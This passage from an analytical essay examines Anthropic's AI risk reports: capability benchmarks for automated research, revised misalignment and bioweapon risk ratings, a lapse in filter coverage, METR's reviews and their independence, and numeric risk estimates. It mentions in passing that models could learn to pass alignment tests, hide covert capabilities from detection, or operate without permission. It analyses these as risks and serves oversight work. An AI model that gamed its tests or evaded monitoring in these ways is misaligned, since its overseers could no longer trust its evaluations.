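| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Level Anthropic associates with replacing its research staff | 85% |

Model 2 closes about 36% of the distance between Mythos 5 and the 85% level, which is a large step for one month. Mowshowitz suspects that the general index underrates Model 2 because Anthropic built it for internal work and may not have trained it in many other skills. CoBench underrates Mythos Preview relative to the other models because its makers removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably.

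If a developer approves a model because it is "only slightly more capable" than the last one, the approval can depend on how the developer measures capability. Anthropic said it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Axios also reports that the company uses Model 2 heavily for its own work and has no plans to release it.

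The inability argument about automated research had changed too. February's survey was about whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. In August, Anthropic argued that its models could not replace its entire research staff, including senior researchers. A model could meet the first standard and still fall well short of the second. By August, according to Mowshowitz, substantial numbers of Anthropic's engineers were saying that AI might replace junior colleagues within several months.

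The August report does consider METR's point that AI could speed up research without fully automating it. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation, which it treats as an early warning. The company believes that its models have accelerated progress by less than that. It most fears an increase in effective scale by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion within a year. It says that the probabilities are hard to assess and that its staff do not agree on a specific figure.

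### What changed between "very low" and "low"

Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low". The incidents had not caused a catastrophe, so they mainly made the assumptions in Anthropic's argument about monitoring and model behaviour less certain. Ord and colleagues recommend correcting risk estimates for this kind of doubt.

Mowshowitz agrees that the risk was at least "low" and would call it "medium". He adds that nobody has strictly defined these levels. His disagreement with Anthropic could therefore be about the danger, the meaning of the words, or both, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone. He became slightly less confident that the risk was low after reading the company's best arguments, because he had expected stronger ones.

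Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also retroactively raised one of February's risk levels from "very low" to "low" in the report's section on chemical and biological weapons. In that section, the company also disclosed a failure of its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not cover these contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The gap already existed when Anthropic listed such classifiers among its protections in February's report.

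The case shows that a risk level can be wrong even if the reasoning about the model is sound. No capability test would have found this problem, because it concerned whether a safeguard was switched on. Reviewers who had only the February report could not have found it either.

### How independent are the reviews?

Reviewers depend on the developer for much of their information. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic (2025) gave METR and an internal stress-testing team the passages it withheld from the public, and asked both whether withholding them was appropriate. METR still had to assume that the company had answered many of its questions in good faith.

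METR signed a nondisclosure agreement to review the automated research argument, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review. Anthropic used neither the veto nor its right to redact sensitive text, and the published review is critical. But if a company can veto reviews, readers cannot tell whether a harsher one went unpublished. METR wants future reviews to be subject only to redaction, not to a veto.

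METR's judgement also varied between arguments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence on sabotage clearly, though METR wanted more analysis in some places. In the automated research review, one problem METR found was how the survey was presented.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. The trust did not request one for the August report. Claude reviewed that report and raised the concern that training might have taught the models to do well on the alignment tests themselves. This criticism is useful, but a Claude model is not an independent reviewer of the risk from Claude models.

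A reviewer can also carry out its own assessment instead of checking a company's argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined the risk that AI agents inside these companies could start operating without permission, a threat also on Anthropic's list of pathways. Assessing four companies in the same month lets a reviewer compare them, but ranking them would not show whether the safest one was safe enough.

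### Could the levels be numbers?

Goemans and colleagues warned that numerical thresholds could suggest a rigour that does not exist, and Anthropic's lack of agreement about the likelihood of harm from automated research supports their warning. If staff disagree by a factor of a hundred, a single published figure would hide the disagreement. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks AI companies are unlikely in practice to make high-assurance safety cases, which show with great confidence that the risk is very small.

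Murray and colleagues' objection to vague words also applies to "very low". METR similarly asked for percentages in the survey because employees who thought the probability was 1% had no way to say so.

The two sides disagree less about putting numbers on parts of an assessment than about putting a number on the total. Anthropic already measures how much traffic its monitors cover and how many test cases they catch. It could also ask employees for percentages and publish the full range of answers where they disagree. Numbers for these parts would help reviewers see which assumptions matter most, even if nobody multiplied the numbers into a total.

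The chance of unknown pervasive misalignment is much harder to estimate. There is no record of models that had it without being detected, and the tests that might detect it rely on the models lacking covert capabilities, so any figure would be mostly a prior opinion. If a developer used 0.1% for this part, the total risk estimate would look precise because the other parts were measured, even though the least certain number might determine most of the total.

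One way to check such opinions is to look at past risk levels. Anthropic published four levels in February and had raised at least one of them by August because it no longer thought the original was right. One revision in four is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from under 1% to about 80%, at 95% confidence. Developers would need to publish many more assessments, and revisit each one later, before readers could use that record to judge how much to doubt a new "very low" rating.
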